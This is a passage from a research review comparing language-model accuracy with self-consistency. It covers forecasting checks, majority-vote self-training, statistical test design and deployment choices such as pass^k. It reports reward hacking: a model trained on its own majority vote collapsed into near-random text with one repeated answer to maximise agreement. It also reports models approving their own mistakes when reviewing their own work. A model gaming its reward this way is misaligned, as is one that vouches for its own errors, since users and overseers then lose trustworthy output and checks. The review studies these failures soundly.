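On the news questions, the three rules that a model cannot pass by always answering 50% had the highest correlations. This may be partly because an uninformed forecaster that stays near 50% will look consistent on the other seven rules. The pattern was weaker on the questions from forecasting sites, where one of the three rules had a correlation of only 0.20.

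A second measure of inconsistency, the number of standard deviations between a set of forecasts and a consistent one, gave overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The models' error rates on college-level MMLU questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency predicted forecasting accuracy at least as well as a general knowledge test did. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested a limited selection of models and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A model's Brier score also depends on how recent its training data is, which has little to do with its skill.

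Even the better models were far from consistent. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of the forecasting-site questions.

### Making a forecaster agree with itself

If consistency and accuracy rise together across models, making one model more consistent might also make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. Their program asked the model a question and some logically related ones, calculated the consistent probabilities a trader would use to profit from inconsistencies in its answers, and returned the corrected probability for the original question.

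The program made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it used, but it did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate. The squared-error example suggests one reason accuracy may not improve. Correcting a pair of forecasts guarantees a lower total error, but the program keeps only one of the pair, and that forecast's error can increase.

Fluri and colleagues found a similar result when they changed the prompt. Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together reduced its strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%. On reworded questions, strong violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, which is about five more out of 104 and could be chance. The improvement showed no sign of carrying over to other types of consistency.

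### Consistency as a sign of philosophical competence

Philosophy is harder to check than forecasting because no later event will settle a philosophical question. Caspar Oesterheld, who wants to make models better at reasoning about philosophy, tested whether their consistency across rewordings could measure their philosophical competence. People who disagree about how good an argument is can usually agree that slightly rewording it should not change its rating.

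His experiment used a dataset in which models rate critiques of arguments and other conceptual work. Models wrote 398 reworded critiques, which he approved by hand. He then sampled 20 to 40 ratings of each version and compared the averages. To prevent a model from looking consistent by giving everything nearly the same rating, he divided the squared difference between the averages by the variance of that model's ratings over the whole dataset. He measured competence by how rarely a model ranked pairs of critiques in the wrong order.

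Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and ranking errors was 0.38 (p = 0.03), so models that made fewer errors tended to be more consistent. That result excludes one extremely inconsistent Qwen3 model. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be chance. A rank correlation, which is less affected by a single extreme value, was about 0.35 with or without that model. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was one of the most consistent.

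Oesterheld considers a second test more important because it varies the prompt and keeps the model the same. He gave GPT-5 Nano 116 random combinations of instructions, examples and temperature. Prompts that made it more consistent also tended to make it rank critiques better, with a correlation of 0.24 (p = 0.01). Consistency accounts for about 6% of the variance in ranking errors, though both measurements were noisy, so the true link may be stronger. The same test on Claude 3 Haiku gave a correlation of 0.03, and he could not collect more data because Anthropic had retired the model. Choosing the most consistent prompt would therefore have helped a little with GPT-5 Nano and probably not at all with Claude 3 Haiku.

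### Training a model on its own majority vote

Training can change a model much more than prompting can. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning without an answer key. For each question, the model produces 64 answers, and training rewards those that match the most common one. After training, a single run is more likely to give the answer that would have won a majority vote.

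The gains were large on mathematics and small on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model, accuracy before and after | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
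| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The models trained on the test questions without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on, so the gains did not come only from adapting to particular questions. On MATH-500, training on the majority vote worked nearly as well as training on the true answers.

Part of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and after training they averaged 624. The model may often have reached the limit or failed to state a final answer, and training on the vote would have taught it to finish. Qwen3-8B also improved, although it had already learned to follow instructions and state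 its answers properly, so this cannot explain all of the improvement.

On AIME 2024, the majority answer that served as the key was at first correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the decisions to give or withhold a reward were correct. This was because Qwen2.5-Math-7B's wrong answers were scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. When the most common answer to a problem is wrong, most other wrong answers still don't match it, so training rightly withholds the reward. But the 92% figure makes the method look safer than it is, because the only answers rewarded on such a problem are wrong.

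### Why accuracy rises and then falls

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain mathematically what this kind of training does to a single question. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. In an idealised update, p becomes

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Each update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, e^(1/β). If β is 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves more slowly, but in the same direction.

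The formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. In the earlier voting examples, a model was right 40% of the time on each of two questions. Training will raise its success rate to 100% on the question where its wrong answers are scattered and lower it to 0% on the question where they are all the same. Run-to-run consistency rises to 100% in both cases.

If training affected each question separately in this way, accuracy would end at the share of questions on which the majority answer was right at the start. But training on one question also affects answers to others, which can raise or lower accuracy. In Zuo and colleagues' results on AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of majority voting before training.

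He et al. trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. They rewarded the model's confidence in its answers instead of agreement with the majority vote, but their theory predicts the same effect from either reward. Only three of the 25 results changed, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became more certain of its original answer.

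In a further test, the model trained on one of six problems for which the reward mostly went to wrong answers. Whichever one it trained on, it then solved two other problems that it had previously got wrong. The researchers chose those two problems, and training on each directly had also corrected the model's answer, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

Training a model on its own majority votes can do more harm than good when it continues for longer on large sets of questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and tested it on competition problems outside the training set. Accuracy peaked at about double its starting level, and with two of the three training sets, this peak matched the one from training on the true answers.

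On the hardest set, 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after about 400–600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. This behavior is an extreme version of model C from the 7 + 8 example.

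He et al. saw the same rise and fall in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They varied the temperature, the number of samples and other settings, and nearly all the versions eventually got worse. The most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Collapse is less likely on small sets of questions. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer per problem and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model soon agreed with itself on every problem, so the training signal faded before the model could learn to give one answer to everything. They also found three ways to prevent or delay collapse on large sets:

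- They stopped training at the best moment, which they identified with a small set of questions with known answers.
- They took the majority votes from the original model and kept them fixed during training.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the questions.

The first needs a small answer key. The other two need none, because researchers can identify easy questions by how often the model's answers agree. But fixed votes are no more accurate than the original model's majority answers, and easy questions help mainly because the majority is more often right on them.

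### What is lost when a model agrees with itself

Training on agreement can reduce the chance of finding a right answer among several attempts. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, chosen so that the model's majority answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps, it gave one answer at least 95% of the time on 66–79% of the problems where it had not been nearly certain before. They compared this model with a version that also received a bonus for rare answers. A separate model then chose the best of 32 solutions to each problem.

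| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Right on a single run | Right when a separate model chooses from 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | 60.3% |
| Trained on agreement | 48.1% | 52.6% |
| Trained on agreement, with a bonus for rare answers | 36.5% | 56.9% |

Training on agreement gave the best single runs but the worst results when a second model could choose among the answers. The second model can choose a right answer only if the samples include one. The trained model produced a right answer at least once in 32 attempts on 56.1% of problems, compared with 71.0% with the bonus.

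The bonus kept more right answers available but nearly eliminated the gain on single runs. Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a simplified model of training on one question, that a bonus that treats all answers alike cannot change which answer is most common. It can slow or prevent the loss of the other answers, but it cannot correct a wrong majority.

When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples doesn't correct it, because extra samples only make the vote more likely to pick that answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore addresses only the errors that come from chance. Its method trains the model more cautiously on questions with a split vote. The method equalled or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it cannot detect a wrong answer that wins by a wide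 margin.

This kind of training also makes agreement a weaker sign that an answer is right. Once trained, the model may repeat its wrong answers as often as its right ones, even if it has become more accurate overall.

Correcting a wrong majority requires information that the vote does not contain. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reduces collapse by taking the reward from a second view of the data and separating it from the model being trained, but the information still comes from models. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a software tool so that a popular wrong answer does not keep gaining votes. He and colleagues also favour outside checks, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof with software, because these do not become less reliable as the model changes. Their early results with checkable problems showed steady improvement without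 collapse. Most long-range forecasts and philosophical questions have no such check.

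## How to test whether the two are independent

The experiments so far have found positive, negative and near-zero associations between accuracy and self-consistency. The table gives one main result from each of the six groups, with its most likely confounder, a third factor that can create or hide an association.

| Study | Type of consistency | What it compares | Association with accuracy | Main confounder |
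|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonagiri and colleagues | Rewording | 9 models | Correlations of 0.28 and 0.62, neither significant | The two scores measure different abilities |
| Lunardi and colleagues | Rewording | 34 models on six tests | −0.51 for small models, 0.79 for larger ones | Models that always pick the same option |
| Mehta | Run-to-run (an agent's actions) | Questions within one model | Accuracy 18–45 points higher where actions varied little | Difficulty of the questions |
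| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Run-to-run (ρ) | 17 of its 18 models (the other succeeded too rarely to estimate ρ) | About 0.65 | Two very weak models |
| Mancoridis and Hitzig | Generator-evaluator | 440 pairs of a model and a concept | More consistent models repeated more clinical mistakes | A habit of answering "yes" |
| Paleka and colleagues | Logical | 8 models, with and without reasoning | More consistent forecasters were more accurate (0.62 and 0.49) | Forecasts near 50% pass most checks |

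Most of these results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. A model's answers can be right more often when they stay the same than when they change, even if the models that agree most with their own output give patients worse advice. Bonagiri and colleagues asked nearly the same question as Lunardi and colleagues, but they tested so few models that the true value of either correlation they reported could be as high as 0.79.

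Accuracy and ρ rose together across agents on business tasks but moved in opposite directions across models on programming problems, with a correlation of about −0.8. Running the same models on both kinds of task would show whether the tasks or the choice of models caused the difference.

### Collecting the answers

Researchers should choose one type of consistency and decide what counts as agreement before they collect answers. For rewording consistency, they also need a rule for which prompts ask the same thing. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A version that adds "think step by step" breaks this rule. For agents, Messing treats a change of harness (the software that supplies an agent's instructions and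 tools) as a change of prompt.

Every model should then answer the same N questions, in several wordings, with K runs of each wording. For a single wording, the squared standard error of the measured accuracy is

(variance between questions) / N + (variance between runs) / (N × K)

Running each question more times reduces only the error from variance between runs, while adding questions also reduces the error from variance between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 answers in total, where the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs. Asking 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than asking ten questions 40 times each.

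With too few questions, the margin of error stays wide no matter how many times each question is run. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents, GPT-6 Astra attempted 20 tasks 15 times each and succeeded on 59% of the 300 runs. The 95% interval is 43% to 74%, because a different 20 tasks could have been much easier or harder. One formula that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend treats all 300 runs as independent, which would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 53% to 65%.

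Three to five runs per question are usually enough to measure ρ. If a model is 50% accurate, then for a fixed total number of answers, the estimate is most precise with about three runs per question when ρ is near 0.7 and about five when ρ is near 0.3. With five runs each, 100 questions give a standard error of about 0.05, and 250 questions reach the 0.03 that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. A more accurate model needs more questions because it makes fewer errors. These calculations assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found to fit real results well.

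Mustahsan and colleagues advise many more runs, 8–16 for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their estimates of ρ took that many runs to settle. The estimates settled slowly partly because the formula is biased upward. A corrected estimate does not have this bias, so it can use fewer runs and more questions.

Researchers should also keep every individual result, because the spread of a model's total scores over several runs is a poor measure of its run-to-run variation. In Wang's simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate of that variation based only on the five totals had a variance about 500 times as large as one based on the individual results.

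### Separating question, wording and run

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied standard statistical methods for measuring uncertainty to language model evaluations. Wang used the same approach to measure two sources of variation across many models and tests: the variance of success rates between questions, and the average variance between runs of the same question. They add up to the total variance of a model's right and wrong results, A(1 − A), and ρ is the share of that total that comes from differences between questions.

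The correction for a small number of runs matters even in a test with many questions, because adding questions reduces random error but not the bias. Wang sampled five answers per question from two models and estimated how much the difference between their success rates varied from question to question. Without the correction, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

If each question has several wordings, the analysis needs more terms. Messing uses a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much each source contributes to the variation. For one language model at one temperature, a simple version is

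result = average + question + wording + (question × wording) + run

The wording term covers prompt versions that make the model more or less accurate on all questions. The question × wording term covers versions that help on some questions and hurt on others. The run term covers differences between answers to the same prompt.

Suppose a model is 50% accurate, so its total variance is 0.25. Questions account for 0.15 of this, the question × wording term for 0.05 and random sampling between runs for 0.05, and no wording is better overall. For two runs of the identical prompt, which share both the question and the wording, ρ is 0.20/0.25, or 0.8. It falls to 0.15/0.25, or 0.6, for two runs with different wordings, which share only the question. Wording and random sampling therefore contribute equally to the inconsistency across wordings.

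A model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same across wordings even if many of its individual answers change. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and the terms involving the prompt made up only 2.7% of the uncertainty in that average. These figures don't show whether individual answers stayed the same. To measure rewording consistency, researchers should compare the question × wording variance with the variance of individual results.

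If a language model judges the answers and marks the same answer differently from run to run, it will make the model under test look inconsistent. The choice of judge also matters. Messing analyzed three language models' ratings of whether chatbots' replies were safe, and found that terms involving the choice of judge made up about 73% of the uncertainty in the average rating. Researchers should therefore have several judges mark a sample of the same answers.

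### Making models comparable

Raw agreement can rise with accuracy even when the clustering of errors does not change. Suppose five models have accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and their errors are equally clustered, with a ρ of 0.5. The chance that two runs are both right or both wrong rises from 0.75 to 0.91, and its correlation with accuracy across the five models is 0.96. The outcome-consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues would have the same correlation with accuracy. Reporting accuracy and ρ avoids this problem.

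In Wang's simplest model, success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters A and 1 − A, which implies a ρ of 0.5 at every accuracy. If real models fitted it exactly, ρ would therefore be unrelated to accuracy. But when Wang fitted the curves more closely, more accurate models had more success rates near 0 or 1, so ρ would tend to rise with accuracy. This evidence is indirect because Wang pooled the answers of models with similar accuracy. Wang also found that distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another model, tended to have fewer success rates near 0 and 1 than other models of the same accuracy, which would give them a lower ρ.

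Models that always give the same answer are still a problem when using ρ. A model that always picks option 1 is right every time on some questions and wrong every time on the rest, so its ρ is 1. Shuffling the options before each run exposes such a model, because with four options its success rate becomes 25% on every question and its ρ falls to 0. Researchers should also count how often a model declines to answer. They can set a limit in advance, such as 90% of answers being the same option or a refusal, and mark the models that exceed it. They can then report the correlation with and without those models.

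To control for difficulty, researchers comparing models should calculate the correlation between accuracy and self-consistency separately for each test, and those studying a single model should compare its answers to equally hard questions.

The mix of tasks can also change which model looks better. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) note in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that rankings of agents depend on the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. They recommend using variance components to check whether an apparent difference between agents just reflects which tasks suit each one. The value of ρ may also depend on the tasks. GPT-6 Astra's ρ was 0.85 on the business tasks, but the width of its interval on *Incident-Arena* implies only about 0.5. The *Incident-Arena* runs combined several settings for reasoning effort, which probably explains some of the drop.

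Models from one family are not independent evidence, because they often have similar training data and methods. Of Lunardi and colleagues' 34 models, 19 belong to the Mistral, Gemma or Llama families. The 18 models in *One Success Isn't Reliability* come from nine developers. If every family has m models, the number of independent models that n models are worth is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)

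where a is the correlation between family members' accuracies and b the correlation between their consistency scores. If both are 0.7, 30 models in families of three are worth only about 15. Researchers can allow for this by grouping the errors by family in the regression, or by repeating the analysis with one model from each family.

### How many models the test needs

A study that finds no significant correlation has shown only that its data are compatible with zero correlation. If the study tested few models, the data may also be compatible with a strong correlation. To show that accuracy and consistency are nearly uncorrelated, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they choose the largest correlation they would consider negligible and show that the true one is smaller.

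A reasonable limit for the correlation is ±0.3, since accuracy would then account for at most 9% of the variance in consistency. The study succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval for the correlation lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the method tests each limit separately at the 5% level.

The table shows what studies of different sizes can achieve if the models are independent. The sizes include those of three existing studies. Bonagiri and colleagues tested nine models, *One Success Isn't Reliability* tested 18, and Lunardi and colleagues tested 34.

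| Models | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 | Chance of showing that a true zero lies within ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.67 | 27% | 0% |
| 18 | 0.47 | 57% | 0% |
| 29 | 0.37 | 80% | 0% |
| 34 | 0.34 | 86% | 6% |
| 93 | 0.20 | over 99% | 80% |

The sample sizes come from a standard approximation that converts a correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power) when the true correlation is r, a study needs about (2.80/z)² + 3 models, which is 29 for r = 0.5 (z = 0.549). If the true correlation is zero, showing that it lies within ±r with the same power takes about (2.93/z)² + 3 models, which is 93 for r = 0.3 (z = 0.310).

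With fewer than 32 models, it is impossible to show that the correlation is within ±0.3 of zero, because even if the observed correlation were exactly zero, its 90% interval would extend beyond those limits. None of the six studies in the table at the start of this section had enough independent models to support a claim that accuracy and consistency are uncorrelated across models. Running more questions on the same models makes each model's scores more precise but doesn't solve this problem.

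Imprecise scores also make a real correlation look weaker. Suppose the true correlation between accuracy and ρ is 0.5 and models' true ρ values have a standard deviation of 0.1. If each estimate of ρ has a standard error of 0.08, researchers can expect to observe a correlation of only about 0.39, even if they measure accuracy perfectly. Detecting it would then take about 50 models instead of 29.

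The correlation can also be near zero when the relationship is curved. In a U shape like the one Lunardi and colleagues found, the falling and rising halves can cancel out, even though accuracy still helps predict consistency. Researchers should therefore plot the scores and test for a curve before calling the two properties independent.

### Predicting failures on new data

For someone choosing a model, it matters less whether accuracy and consistency are correlated than whether consistency helps predict failures once accuracy is known. Researchers could test this in four steps:

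1. Measure each model's accuracy and consistency on one set of questions.
2. Count its failures on a different set, preferably taken from real use.
3. Predict those failures from accuracy alone, and then from accuracy and consistency together.
4. Compare the two predictions on model families that played no part in fitting them.

The test needs new data because some predictions are true of the old data by arithmetic alone. Suppose two models each succeed on 80% of runs, and ρ is 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The first will succeed twice in a row on about 77% of the original tasks, and the second on about 69%. The first model will keep this advantage on new tasks only if its errors are more clustered than the second's there too, and GPT-6 Astra's two values of ρ show that they may not be.

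Mancoridis and Hitzig came closest to this design in their clinical study. They suggest using such scores before deployment to identify models whose work may need human oversight or an outside check. But they did not test whether the scores could predict mistakes by models outside the study.

That check is especially important with few models. Adding any measure to a regression improves its fit to the data already collected. With nine models and accuracy already included, a column of random numbers would explain, on average, one seventh of the remaining variation, though it would explain none in new models.

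A hospital or company testing a single model can run a similar test across questions instead of across models. It would predict which answers are wrong from each question's difficulty, then add the agreement between repeated runs and check whether the predictions improve on questions set aside for testing. A few hundred questions with known answers may be enough if the model gets a reasonable number of them wrong.

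## Choosing benchmarks and deciding when to trust a model

The fixed-error model gets the same 90% of questions right every time, while the scattered-error model has a 10% chance of error on every question. The two are equally accurate but need different safeguards.

A majority vote over five runs raises the scattered-error model's accuracy to about 99.1%, because at least three of the five runs are almost always right. It leaves the fixed-error model at 90%. An audit, in which people check one answer to every question, is more useful for the fixed-error model. It finds all of that model's mistakes, which are the same on every run, so staff can handle those questions themselves. It will also show that the scattered-error model got about 10% wrong, but that model will fail on different questions next time.

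| What the operator does | Fixed-error model | Scattered-error model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a single answer | 90% right | 90% right |
| Takes a majority vote of five runs | 90% right | 99.1% right |
| Tries up to five times, with a perfect checker | 90% solved | over 99.9% solved |
| Needs all five runs to succeed | 90% of tasks | 59% of tasks |
| Gives staff every question that failed an audit | 100% right on the rest | 90% right on the rest |

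Which kind of error is better therefore depends on how the model is used. An audit also helps only if the same questions recur or the errors share a recognisable feature, such as a topic.

Real models make both kinds of error. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the formula N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) for the number of independent votes that N runs are worth. For repeated runs of one model, ρ is the clustering index. At a ρ of 0.3, eight runs are worth 2.6 votes. At 0.74, the median in the LeetCode experiment, they are worth 1.3, and adding more runs can't raise this above 1.35. The formula is only a rough guide because it describes the average of the runs, not their majority.

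Some models make nearly the same errors on every run. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), researchers had models predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. For the group of voters that the models represented worst, using five runs instead of one left the error about the same.

### A single answer to one person

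For a patient who asks one question and acts on the answer, accuracy decides. Both models have a 10% chance of misleading her.

If she asks twice and gets the same answer, how much more she should trust it depends on the model's consistent-error rate, which is how often it repeats the same wrong answer. Two matching answers from the scattered-error model are right at least 98.8% of the time. Two matching answers from the fixed-error model are right 90% of the time, the same as a single answer.

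She could also ask other models, but they may share the mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each 70% accurate and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 95% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user without the answer key could not know which one.

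### The same action many times

Suppose a company handles ten kinds of refund, 100 times each. If the fixed-error model and the scattered-error model are both 90% accurate, each will get about 100 of the 1,000 refunds wrong. The fixed-error model gets every refund of one kind wrong, while the scattered-error model gets about ten of each kind wrong. If every error costs the same and staff can correct it later, accuracy is still the right measure.

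When a single failure spoils the whole series, pass^k is the deciding measure. A payroll that must be right every month for a year needs 12 successes in a row. The fixed-error model gets all 12 right for 90% of payrolls, and the scattered-error model does so for 28%. k should match the number of runs between human checks. Accuracy is a poor substitute for pass^k, since GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 had almost the same accuracy but very different pass^20 scores.

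Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum consistency and safety scores before moving an agent from a pilot to real use. For consistency, pass^k would be a safer measure than their own outcome-consistency score, which is also at its maximum for an agent that always fails.

### Retries with a reliable checker

When software can test each attempt, for example by running a program, the measure to use is pass@k, and scattered errors are an advantage.

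*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that, across three models and 150 questions, the majority vote of 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. A checker that always picked a right response when there was one could therefore gain about 9 points over voting. It could not gain more because none of the 16 responses was right in 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong.

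The checker has to test whether the answer is right, not just whether it has the right form. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) describes models that planned workflows, which are sequences of software steps. In repeated votes with Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won again in 24 of 25 cases. Many wrong plans in the study had a valid structure but used an unsuitable tool or connected the steps incorrectly.

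Retries can also do harm if the checker is unreliable. Suppose it accepts one wrong answer in ten, at random. On a question that the fixed-error model always gets wrong, the checker has a 41% chance of accepting a wrong answer within five attempts, compared with 10% for a single attempt.

### A model reviewing its own work

The consistent-error rate matters most here, measured as the share of its own mistakes that a model marks as correct. Generator-evaluator consistency can't replace it, because a tendency to answer "yes" can inflate that score, and in the clinical study, more consistent models repeated more mistakes.

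Models seem especially likely to accept their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as reviewers of answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, even after the study adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was and how readily reviewers accepted each writer's errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in text from elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" after an error often made the model correct it, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the failures.

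A different model may therefore be a better reviewer, but the evidence for this is weaker. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the study's logs. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude. Song could not fully verify the records of Claude's reviews. Planted errors may also be easier for a model to notice than its own mistakes.

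### Similar cases that need the same treatment

Rewording consistency is the measure to use when a model needs to give different people the same information. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives two examples. A bank may break disclosure rules if it gives customers different information depending on how they phrase a question, and two job applicants who ask in different words what to revise for the same interview may get different lists of topics. Accuracy is not enough, because both answers can be correct and still put one applicant at a disadvantage.

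A model can give different answers even when the wording is identical. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 cases from US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 reduced each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and changed the names so that models would be less likely to recognise the case. Three models then decided each case 20 times at temperature zero.

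| Model | Cases in which the verdict changed at least once in 20 runs | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These percentages overstate the chance that two litigants with the same case would get different verdicts, since a case counts as unstable if even one run in 20 differs. Even if every unstable case had split ten to ten, two runs would disagree on about 6% of cases for Claude and 27% for Gemini. The actual rates are lower, though still high for a court. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a custody question by coin toss.

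Claude's verdicts changed in only a quarter as many cases as GPT-4o's, yet it agreed with the court no more often. This is weak evidence that accuracy and consistency are independent, because all three models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The published margin of error, about 1 percentage point, was calculated as if each model's 10,000 answers were independent. Because those answers cover only 500 different cases, the margin should be about 4 points, so no model is clearly better or worse than chance.

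The court's decision is also a doubtful answer key when the judges disagreed. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed only in the weight given to each argument.

A court could get identical verdicts from identical prompts by storing the model's first answer, but that answer might still be arbitrary, and real cases never arrive in identical words. A better test would change only details that should not matter in law, such as the order in which the parties appear. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge should be open to persuasion, but not so easily persuaded that the more skilful advocate always wins. Perfect consistency would therefore be a fault if it stopped a better legal argument from ever changing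 the verdict.

### When accuracy alone is enough

A buyer who only wants to rank models by accuracy can often rely on one accuracy score for each if the gaps are wide, since rewording questions barely changed the overall ranking of 34 models. Accuracy is also nearly enough on tasks with one right answer where models score close to 100%, since their answers can rarely change between runs. But even 99% accuracy is not enough for long unattended use, because pass^20, the chance that a model gets a task right in all 20 runs, could still be anywhere from 82% to 99%.

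Some benchmarks combine accuracy and consistency in one score. *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes "consistent accuracy", which counts a question as correct only if the model gets the original and every variant right. The variants shuffle the options, replace the letters A to D with emojis, or turn the question into a true/false one. Platypus2-13B was 57.1% accurate on the original MMLU questions, but its consistent accuracy was 37.6% with the first two kinds of variant and 29.4% with all three.

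Consistent accuracy suits a buyer who needs a model to be right however a question is presented, and it gives less credit for lucky guesses. But it doesn't separate the effects of accuracy and consistency. With shuffled options and emojis, Llama 2-13B and Vicuna-7B had almost the same consistent accuracy, 30.3% and 30.0%, although their ordinary accuracies were 55.7% and 49.8%. The score also treats repeating the same wrong answer the same as giving a different wrong answer each time, so it cannot show the consistent-error rate.

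Consistent accuracy is also largely a measure of accuracy, because it requires correct answers. The correlation between the two is about 0.96 in the published MMLU results for 23 models.

The true/false variant is also flawed because Zhou, Wang and colleagues asked only about the correct option, so a model that approved everything would score 100%. Baichuan2-7B scored 88.5% on these questions but only 54.3% on the original Chinese test. Vicuna-13B scored 28.3% on the true/false version of MMLU, well below chance, which suggests a habit of answering "incorrect".

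Separate scores avoid these problems. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, report accuracy, the share of programming questions that a model solves at least once, and the share that it solves every time. They found that lowering the temperature to zero raised the "every time" score, by an amount that varied by model, but changed accuracy little, a difference that a single combined score could not have shown.

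### What repeated runs cost

Honarvar and colleagues collected 1.32 million answers from 22 models, or 30,000 per model at each of two temperatures. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme needed 10,000 answers per model, plus a second call for each answer to extract the verdict. Because o1 was expensive, they tested it on only 50 cases. It changed its verdict in 14 of them, or 28%, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points.

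Evaluators can save money by repeating only part of a test. Asking 500 questions once and then asking a random 100 of them four more times takes 900 answers, compared with 2,500 for asking every question five times. If a model's accuracy is 90%, the 500 first answers estimate it with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the repeated questions give a rough estimate of ρ.

High reliability takes much more testing to establish. An agent that succeeds in all 20 runs of a task could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The extra testing makes sense for an agent that will issue thousands of refunds without supervision, but rarely for an assistant when a person reads every draft it writes.

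### What evaluators should report

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, the conditions under which the system will operate, and documented evidence. For accuracy and consistency, that means reporting at least:

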